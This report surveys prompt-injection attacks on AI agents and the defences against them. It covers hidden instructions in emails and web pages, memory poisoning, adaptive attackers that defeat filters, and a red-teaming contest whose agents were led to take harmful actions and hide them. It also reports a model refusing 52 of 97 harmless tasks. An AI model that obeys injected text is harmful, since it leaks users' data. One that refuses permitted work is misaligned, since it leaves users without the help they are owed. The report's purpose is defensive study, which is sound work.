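OpenAI describes an attack as needing a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands. Developers have good reason to concentrate on the ways a program sends data out. They can at least try to list them all, and can then test each one without predicting how an attacker will phrase a hidden instruction.

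Zapier's authenticated confirmation and Amazon's removal of links contained the harm in this sense, each within a narrow area. Lockdown Mode contains it across a much wider area, for the features it covers. OpenAI's address check and Anthropic's amended rule probably contain it too, but each closes only one route for data to leave, and both are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last. ChatGPT's original check in 2023 only reduced the leak. The changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot stopped particular attacks and some of their variants, but left enough of the design in place to allow the next attack. When GPTs replaced plugins, the same risk continued under a new name.

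None of these steps stopped a model from following instructions in a stranger's text, which matters most when the harm stays inside the product. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Personal in which summarising a web page could store the page's instructions in Copilot's permanent memory. They would influence every later conversation until the user found and deleted them, even if the user changed their password. Greshake's group had shown the same effect in a mock application in 2023. Varonis reported the attack to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches in August 2026. Blocking outgoing links would have prevented the data theft in another part of CoSnitch, but it would not have removed the stored instructions.

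Data can also leak through a feature that the user wants. If the small firm's office assistant stopped loading outside pictures and opening unfamiliar links, a stranger could no longer use hidden instructions in an email to leak the firm's messages that way. But the stranger could still try to make the assistant leak them with its sending tool, which the firm installed to send email.

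## Whether newer models resist injected instructions better

The office assistant needs its sending tool, so its security depends largely on whether the model follows instructions in a stranger's email. On most tests, the newest models follow such instructions far less often than models released only months earlier. But the improvement varies widely between developers and between tasks, and it isn't closely related to how capable a model is.

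### What an attack success rate measures

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has at least three different attack success rates. On a test by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack got through 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues recorded a rate of 0.5% in a public competition on Gray Swan's platform, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). They later reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks against every model, and 2.5% of those worked on Opus 4.5. The rates differ because the tests used different attacks. The competition's average includes beginners' clumsy attempts, while the rerun used only attacks that had already beaten some model.

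The success rate also depends on whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios. Suppose a tester puts the office assistant in 20 scenarios and makes ten attempts in each. If ten of the 200 attempts succeed, the per-attempt rate is 5%. If all ten successes come from one scenario, the per-scenario rate (the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded) is also 5%, and the developer has one weakness to look for. If they come from ten different scenarios, the per-scenario rate is 50% and the weakness is general.

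The Decoder also reports that attackers on Gray Swan's test had a 33.6% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 4.5 within ten attempts, and a 63% chance within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, those figures would be 38% and 99%. The reported figures are lower, especially the second, so the successes must cluster in some scenarios.

The figures fit well with a simple model in which no attack works in 37% of the scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the rest. This model gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100. Real scenarios surely vary more, and a longer attack might succeed in some scenarios that resisted 100 attempts. Still, it seems that a patient attacker was almost certain to succeed in some scenarios but could fail 100 times in others.

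Tests also differ in whether the attacker can adapt. A fixed set of recorded attacks is easy to rerun and is the same for every model, which makes it useful for comparisons. Adaptive attackers are a harder test, but the results are harder to compare because they depend on the attackers' skill and patience.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they tested, using automated attackers that work in a loop. The attackers generate candidate attacks, score them against the defended model, and use the best to write the next batch. In one version the attacking model also learns from its scores, and in another it makes small changes to promising attacks.

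All four types of defence did badly against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting, which marks text so that the model can tell what to trust, let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A model that Meta had trained to resist injection let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the best filter, PIGuard, let through 71%.

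The fourth idea is to hide a check from the attacker. A defence called MELON runs the task twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON treats it as injected. The automated attacker got past this check 76% of the time with no information about it, and 95% of the time with information about how it worked.

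Many of the texts that got past the filters read like routine office notices, with no obvious attempt to override the user. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block much real office mail. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks with little downside.

The automated attackers had some unrealistic advantages. For example, they had access to the filter's confidence score for each verdict, which an outsider attacking a commercial product normally wouldn't. The human contestants had less information but did better. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded in every case.

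Most of these defences came from research papers, and none is the training that Anthropic or OpenAI gives its latest models, so the study doesn't show that those models would fail 90% of the time.

### A public competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose staff are among the paper's authors. The website hid the models' names so that contestants couldn't choose targets by reputation.

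The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Contestants usually had to make the agent both take a harmful action and leave no trace of it in its final answer. A program checked the action and a language model judged the answer.

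Some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37. For each model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the contestants did not run out of working attacks, even against the strongest models.

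The rerun included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and they worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the strongest attacks exploit something common to how developers train models to follow instructions. One template, with small wording changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Companies with weaker models therefore have good reason to study the attacks that beat their rivals' models.

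The contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong because the rates average over all contestants, and a skilled attacker would do better than average. The rates also exclude some attacks that did real harm but were disqualified for leaving a trace. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates, since most models faced between 130 and 160 different contestants, and the number of contestants had no clear effect on how often attacks succeeded.

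### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

In 2026 Anthropic replaced Gray Swan's older test with one from a later round of the same competition, because several successive Claude models had achieved perfect or near-perfect scores on the old one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the new test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.5% and 0.2%.

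The earlier figure of 33.6% within ten attempts and the newer figure of 2.0% within 15 come from different tests and can't be compared directly. The older test covered only agents that call tools, while the newer one adds coding and the control of a computer screen. The testers also used different attacks and chose them differently. Some of the fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 is surely real, but nobody can calculate how much from these numbers.

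The new test does allow comparisons between developers. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time and against its predecessor, GPT-5.5, 20.8% of the time. The best model from outside Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic ran the comparison and helped build the test, so it is not neutral. However, it tested its own models without their added safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Any bias from this difference would have favoured the rivals.

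A more serious limitation is that the attacks predate Opus 5, so nobody had adapted them to it. Anthropic acknowledges that fixed sets of attacks can mislead, citing Nasr and colleagues, so it adds three tests of its own with more adaptive attackers. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts in each scenario. Shade practises on older models before attacking the new one in the coding test, and on the test scenarios themselves in the computer-use test. For the browser test, professional testers supplied attacks for 129 situations, with ten attempts in each.

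The table gives the results for four models released in 2026, all with extended reasoning switched on and without added safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's newer test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Coding, per attempt | 7.03% | 0.45% | 0.31% | 0.56% |
| Computer use, per attempt | 7.14% | 0.82% | 2.25% | 0.54% |
| Browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 29.7% | 0.93% | 3.70% |

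Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on every test, by a factor of about 3 to 13. This is strong evidence of progress between two models in the same series, because the four tests use different attackers and different tasks. But the order of the other models changes from test to test. Sonnet 5 was the best of the four in coding and in the browser, and the worst on Gray Swan's test. A company that chose a model based on one test could easily choose badly for its intended work.

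In the browser test, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and against Opus 4.8 in 81. Within those scenarios, attacks succeeded nearly as often against Opus 5 (slightly more than four in ten attempts) as against Opus 4.8 (about five in ten). Opus 5 is therefore safer mainly because attacks work in far fewer scenarios. The coding results are less concentrated, with about 45 successes across 13 of the 40 scenarios.

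A change in the test can easily be mistaken for a change in the model. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In the later coding test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7% of the time. Opus 4.8 may have been worse at resisting them, but more likely the later test used a stronger attacker or harder scenarios.

Results for computer use look more encouraging. Within 200 attempts, attackers beat Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which matches 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. In the later test, which also had 14 scenarios, attackers beat Opus 4.8 in seven and Opus 5 in one. If Anthropic kept the same scenarios, the improvement within half a year was very large, though Shade may have changed between tests.

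### Does resistance come with capability?

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Attacks tended to succeed less often against more capable models, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. This is weak support for the expectation, often held by people who take the hardening view, that safety will improve along with everything else and a company need only wait for a better model.

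Capability seems to matter more among models from the same developer. In the competition, Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 4.5, which did better than the small Haiku 4.5. On Gray Swan's newer test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against the two less capable versions of GPT-5.6. Newer models can also improve sharply on older ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. They conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

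Anthropic's 2026 models also show that greater capability doesn't guarantee better resistance to injected instructions. Mythos 5 is considerably more capable than Sonnet 5, but browser attacks worked on it about 30 times as often. This weakness was hard to foresee because Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark when Anthropic introduced it. Anthropic singled out resistance to injection as an area where Sonnet 5 had particularly improved on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5's training may have included more of the kind of attack found in web pages.

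A cheap model can have much of an expensive model's resistance to injected instructions even when it is far less capable. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. In a test of multi-stage hacking, Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Anthropic's larger models on a Gray Swan test, mainly when it controlled a computer through the screen.

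Letting a model reason at length before it acts doesn't reliably help either. In the rerun, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. For Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the rate from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to notice a trick, but it may also give it more chances to convince itself to follow the injected instruction. These figures don't show which happened.

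Developers can't count on a more capable model to resist injected instructions better. Resistance depends on what the developer trains for, and a model may have it for one kind of work but not another.

### What auto mode adds

The browser rates in the table are for models without safeguards. Customers always have at least some safeguards in Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the browser test. The strongest set, auto mode, stopped every attack on Opus 5.

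Auto mode's two layers are a set of probes that scan what tools return and a classifier that can block the model's attempted tool calls. When the office assistant reads a stranger's email, the probes might flag the hidden instruction. If they miss it and the assistant tries to forward the firm's messages, the classifier might still block the attempt.

Two layers help most when they make different mistakes. If each missed 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% would get past both. If they missed the same attacks, up to 5% would. Anthropic argues that its layers fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions. This is a more sensible design than stacking two similar filters on the same text. But both layers still rely on judgement, and when Nasr and colleagues combined several filters, their attackers got past all of them.

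Much of the protection in the browser comes from this software, as the results for the older models show. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without it, but only one of 1,290 succeeded when it was on. For Mythos 5, the success rate fell from 29.7% to zero. In this test, a model with poor resistance behind auto mode was practically as safe as a model with good resistance. Developers who use Opus 5 through Anthropic's API and build the surrounding software themselves don't automatically get the same protection.

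The probes are less effective on their own. In the coding test, they cut the attack success rate for Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to 4. For Mythos 5, the rate barely changed, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Few attacks succeeded, so chance could explain the rise. Anthropic published no browser results with the probes alone, so it isn't clear how much the classifier contributed to the zero result there.

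Zero successes in 129 situations also doesn't prove that attacks never work. If attacks worked in about 2% of similar situations, a test of this size would still have a 5% chance of recording no successes. The same calculation applies to the outside test that Anthropic commissioned for Claude Code. Willison identifies the testers as a firm called Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were ten runs of each scenario, so the result is compatible with a weakness in about 4% of such scenarios. Both calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test.

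In August 2026, Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's program with auto mode on. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the numbers behind Rehberger's claim of an 80% success rate. The main attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger pointed out that these samples are small. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

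Even 15% would be far from zero. Willison notes that in a few of Rehberger's runs, auto mode made things worse by blocking the agent's attempt to stop the harmful program. The attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, so it doesn't strictly contradict the test results. But Rehberger studied one particular defence and designed an attack for it, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, and he succeeded within weeks of auto mode becoming the default.

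For earlier models, Anthropic reported results from a live programme in which outsiders attacked the newest model for rewards. The programme for Opus 5 was still being set up when its system card appeared, so the published figures include no comparable attacks by outsiders aimed specifically at it.

### Does training bring lasting resistance?

One well-known way to train models to resist injected instructions is the instruction hierarchy, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2024. It teaches a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and text from tools lowest. The model still has to work out where each piece of text came from. If it judges by style, as Ye and colleagues found, it may give the highest rank to a web page written like a system prompt.

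Nasr and colleagues attacked three defences that train a model on examples of known attacks. One of them, StruQ, trains the model to keep instructions and data separate, and the automated attacker beat it in every case they tried. Most of the successful attacks on these defences imitated system-level instructions. The models had learned to recognise the attacks in their training, but the new attacks were different enough to succeed.

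Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where researchers spent years trying to stop small changes to a picture from fooling a model. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures failed there too. The method that gave meaningful resistance was to generate new attacks against the model throughout its training, aimed at its current weaknesses. Even then, the model resisted only the kinds of attack it had trained on.

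OpenAI is trying something similar with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. It trains GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing, and uses the attacks to make its other models more robust. The attacks change as the model learns, which avoids the main fault of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. The lesson from image recognition suggests that this approach could still fall short for text. A program can search the limited range of small changes to a picture, but an attacker can write almost anything, and GPT-Red can only prepare a model for the kinds of text it generates.

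Claude models have so far kept their resistance to injected instructions from one version to the next, at least on Anthropic's tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the models that followed Mythos 5 and its public version, notes that they resist indirect injection better than before. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described Opus 5.5 as more resistant than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is slightly more cautious, reporting similar or better results on every injection test.

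According to the same summary, Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. It also refused malicious requests from users least often of the models Anthropic compared. Pogorelec reports that on the computer-use version of this refusal test, the small Haiku 5.5 refused more often than Opus 5.5. Resisting instructions that a third party has hidden in text and refusing a harmful user are separate skills, and training can improve one while the other gets worse. A company that moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 for better protection against injection would be wise to rerun its other safety tests.

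The attacks used in tests have advanced along with the models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, sets agents long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor bases the attacks on ones it has found in real products, and a program checks whether each attack did the intended damage. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every developer, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was released to selected users in October 2026. It says it knows of no other benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against that model. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if its results are right, the other benchmarks failed partly because their attacks were too easy.

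## Limits enforced outside the model

Even the most resistant models follow some injected instructions, so a developer who wants a firm limit has to build it into the code around the model. Code can provide guarantees that training can't, but these limits also stop agents from doing some of the work people want from them. The dispute is mainly about whether users will accept that loss in exchange for a dependable limit.

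### Removing one part of the trifecta

Removing any one part of Willison's lethal trifecta stops a theft through the office assistant. If the assistant reads only mail from inside the firm, it never receives the stranger's instructions. If it has no access to confidential mail, it has nothing confidential to steal. If it can't send anything out, the data can't leave the firm, however persuasive the instructions are.

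This argument holds for any wording of the attack, provided the developer has really removed the part, which can be hard to do. In September 2025 the document app Notion released an agent with a web search tool that also accepted complete web addresses. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes how hidden text in a PDF could make the agent leak a firm's client list through that tool. Few people would think of a search tool as a way to send data out. Users can also create the trifecta themselves by combining tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic. Willison warns that no vendor can protect them when they do this.

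Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule to follow until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions. Meta also widens the third property, sending data out, to include changing anything, so deleting a file counts.

Meta gives the example of an email bot much like the office assistant. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real data, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The small firm would probably choose the last option, because its assistant needs to read strangers' mail and use the firm's data. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that limiting recipients to coworkers prevents only data theft. An attacker could still have the assistant ask a coworker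 to approve something risky or ignore an alert.

Because the rule applies to one session at a time, the developer also has to treat any notes the agent saved earlier as untrusted. Otherwise the agent would treat an instruction it saved from a malicious web page in one session as its own memory in the next. Meta says the rule doesn't cover false information in an answer, and that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning.

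### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) lets an agent keep all three parts of the trifecta but controls what outside text can affect. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, in which one model plans and uses tools while another, without tools, reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains the gap that CaMeL's designers found in his proposal and how they closed it.

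Suppose the office assistant's user asks it to send a contract to the address in the supplier's latest message. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that fetches the message, has the reading model find the address, fetches the contract and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the message and labels it as text from outside.
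3. The reading model returns an email address. The planning model never sees the answer, and the interpreter labels the address as derived from the message.
4. Before the sending tool runs, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that contracts may go only to addresses the firm already trusts. If the address isn't one of them, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user.

If the supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to forward all the firm's mail, the reading model may follow it, but that model has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards mail. A cleverer attacker would get the reading model to return the wrong address, and the dual LLM design would then send the contract to the attacker. CaMeL stops at the policy check because the interpreter has recorded where the address came from.

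The labels, called capabilities in CaMeL, can also record who may read a piece of data. A policy can therefore stop the assistant from putting confidential figures in a reply to someone outside the firm, even when the user asked for a reply.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's basic guarantee is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as keeping the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it can't add a step. With policies in place, CaMeL also blocks any tool call whose inputs come from a source they forbid. This second guarantee depends on the quality of the policies, which people have to write and maintain. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this limitation and say that prompt injection is not fully solved.

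Neither guarantee covers text that misleads the user without triggering an action. If the user asks when the delivery will come, a hostile message can still make the reading model answer Friday instead of Thursday. CaMeL also does not protect a user who pastes hostile text into the request, because the planning model trusts whatever the user writes. The planning model trusts tool descriptions too, so a malicious tool supplier could attack it through them.

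The interpreter also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss one that Garby and colleagues found. Suppose a program marks an invoice as normal and changes the mark to urgent only if the supplier's message mentions a deadline. If it doesn't, the interpreter may label the "normal" mark as trusted, even though the supplier's text determined it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make programs hard to analyse, and recommends a purpose-built language. Engineers can fix such faults as they would other software bugs.

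A more serious problem arises when several agents work together. Suppose the firm splits its assistant into a manager, a reader and a sender, each protected by CaMeL. The manager can't read the supplier's text, but its program may paste that text into the sender's instructions. The sender treats the manager as its user, so it trusts the whole instruction, including any command the supplier hid there. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-5.2, in a test where fictional job applicants' details went from a database to an outside address. They also prove that the guarantee fails in any such hierarchy with an untrusted source if users can ask for any tool's result and have one agent pass it to another.

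The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool out of the instructions. It stopped every attack in its developers' tests.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with 97 ordinary tasks involving email, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Other groups later confirmed the security result but found a larger drop in task performance.

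In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with six kinds of attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues used a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task. They set no policies, so their results show the effect of advance planning alone. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack, and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Tasks, undefended | Tasks, CaMeL | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, CaMeL | Tested by |
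|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | 15.5% | 0.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

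Neither group is neutral, since Li and colleagues were promoting a rival design and Ilia Shumailov helped write both the CaMeL paper and *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. But their results support the same conclusion, as does a third test in *SecureClaw* (2026), which also presents a competing system. In that test, none of 629 attacks got past an adapted CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

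CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models get better at planning. GPT-4.1's completion rate fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 13. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the setting looked like a security test. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without a defense and 84.4% with CaMeL. The trend isn't perfectly regular, since on a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks Fable 5 lost 21 points and GPT-5.5 lost five.

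This supports the design view, but the same table shows that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. On this test, adding CaMeL would reduce usefulness by 13 points with no measured gain in security. However, AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating zero successful attacks as general immunity. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition that produced successful attacks on all 13 models tested. CaMeL adds protection that doesn't depend on the model recognising new attacks.

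That protection is narrower than the AgentDojo scores suggest. When Li and colleagues also tested CaMeL with Qwen3-max on three other benchmarks, 10% to 35% of attacks succeeded. One benchmark puts the hostile text in tool descriptions, which CaMeL trusts. On the benchmark where CaMeL did worst, attackers spread false information through many records over a long task. This probably works by corrupting the data the plan relies on, which control-flow integrity doesn't prevent. Stricter policies might have stopped some of these attacks.

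CaMeL is also slow. In a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases it took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent.

### Agents that can do less

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described in 2025. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, so they ask what useful agents developers can build by limiting what each one can do.

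The strictest pattern, the action selector, lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions but never shows it the results. A shop's chatbot could link to a customer's last order but couldn't discuss what was in it. In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. An injection can then change the body of an email the user wanted to send, but it can't cause a second email. The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model with no tools, which returns a constrained answer, such as yes or no. If the task is to find invoices, a hostile file can at most cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice.

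The next two patterns are the dual LLM and CaMeL's own approach, in which the plan is a program. The last, context minimisation, deletes the user's request before the model writes its final answer. It is meant to protect against hostile users, such as a customer trying to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected planning in advance to have few drawbacks for an email assistant if the model could write a flexible enough plan, but GPT-4.1 evidently couldn't. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. If an ordinary agent opens a message and finds it needs another file, it can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for that.

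Some requests leave almost nothing to plan, such as when a user tells the assistant to do whatever a supplier's message asks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeed far more often on requests like this, where the user names no action, than on precise ones. They also observe that people usually leave at least some details to the agent. The requests most vulnerable to attack are therefore also the hardest for a planner to handle safely, and better planning cannot fully solve this problem.

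Newer designs are meant to recover some of the lost flexibility. ToolFence turns the user's request into a list of permissions before the agent starts. Each permission covers a tool, where its inputs may come from and how often the agent may use it. Ordinary code checks every call against the list. The agent still works step by step, and if it needs a permission that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether to grant it. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues report that ToolFence stopped every attack and lowered task completion by only two points, but tasks took 1.6 times as long as they did with no defence.

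In a harder test of ToolFence with Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% without the checks on inputs. Removing the model that grants extra permissions barely changed the attack success rate, but completed tasks fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. In that test, at least, most of the security came from code, and the model's judgement mainly made the agent more useful. With Qwen3-max, 29% of the long-running attacks still succeeded against ToolFence.

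Limits on an agent's actions hold up better than filters against attackers who adapt. Ma and colleagues built an automated attacker that sees only whether each attempt worked. PIGuard, a filter, had stopped all of the fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the automated attacker got through 28% of the time. Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, only Progent, which restricts tool calls to the user's task, still held against the automated attacker. But in the *SecureClaw* comparison, Progent let through at least 20 of the 629 attacks, though it completed about twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL.

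These limits most hamper agents that operate a computer through its screen. Button positions and cookie notices are unpredictable, so the planner has to write a branch for every possibility. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Policies help little because a click can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file. An attacker can also exploit a branch the planner wrote, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this to make attacks less likely to succeed, but not to rule them out.

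### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox requires much less of the model, since the agent can plan and act freely inside it. This suits coding agents, which can do most of their work on a copy of the project. A sandbox also helps against the malicious software package that Willison thought auto mode couldn't stop, because the package can steal only what is in the sandbox.

A sandbox's weak point is whatever it has to let through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the office assistant's problem as an example. If the sandbox permits email, an injection can make the assistant send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL could block that message because it checks where the contents came from, which a rule about network connections can't do. Lists of approved sites failed for much the same reason.

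A developer can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack. After researchers showed that Google's coding tool Antigravity could leak passwords for cloud services, Willison recommended giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. A thief would then get very little, although theft would be no less likely.

### Approval by habit

Nearly all these designs rely on a person to decide the hard cases. CaMeL can prompt the user about an unknown address, and Meta's rule requires supervision for any agent with all three properties. The best evidence on how well this works is Anthropic's experiment, in which most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

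Fatigue, the usual explanation for that result, seems to account for at most part of it, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. Asking less often would help only a little if people also can't tell what they are approving. A question about sending a contract to an unfamiliar address may be easier to judge than a line of code, though the experiment didn't test that.

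Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Willison points out that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was jet-lagged. The interface also matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email draft to be fairly easy to review on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant. Approval also works poorly for agents that run in the background, and Meta admits that its rule doesn't handle this case well.

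### What products had adopted by late 2026

Widely used products enforce much narrower limits than CaMeL does. They mostly restrict where data can go and leave the model free to choose each step as it reads.

| Product | Limit in code | On by default? | Known way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | Browses only stored copies of pages | No | Personal users can turn it off for a single chat |
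| ChatGPT, link check | Opens an address automatically only if a public index already has it | Yes | The user can accept the warning |
| Claude, opening web pages | Opens only addresses that the user typed or a search returned | Yes | The user can paste in an address |
| Claude Cowork | Contacts only listed domains | Yes | In January 2026, an attacker could receive files through a listed domain |
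| Google Antigravity, browser agent | Visits only listed sites | Yes, in November 2025 | The default list included a site that records requests |

Most users will never notice the limits that are on by default. Lockdown Mode gives the strongest protection in the table but removes the most features, and OpenAI leaves it off by default. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. Businesses have to decide many of these limits for themselves. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells their security teams that a valid login doesn't settle which actions an agent may take, and that they must check on whose behalf it is acting.

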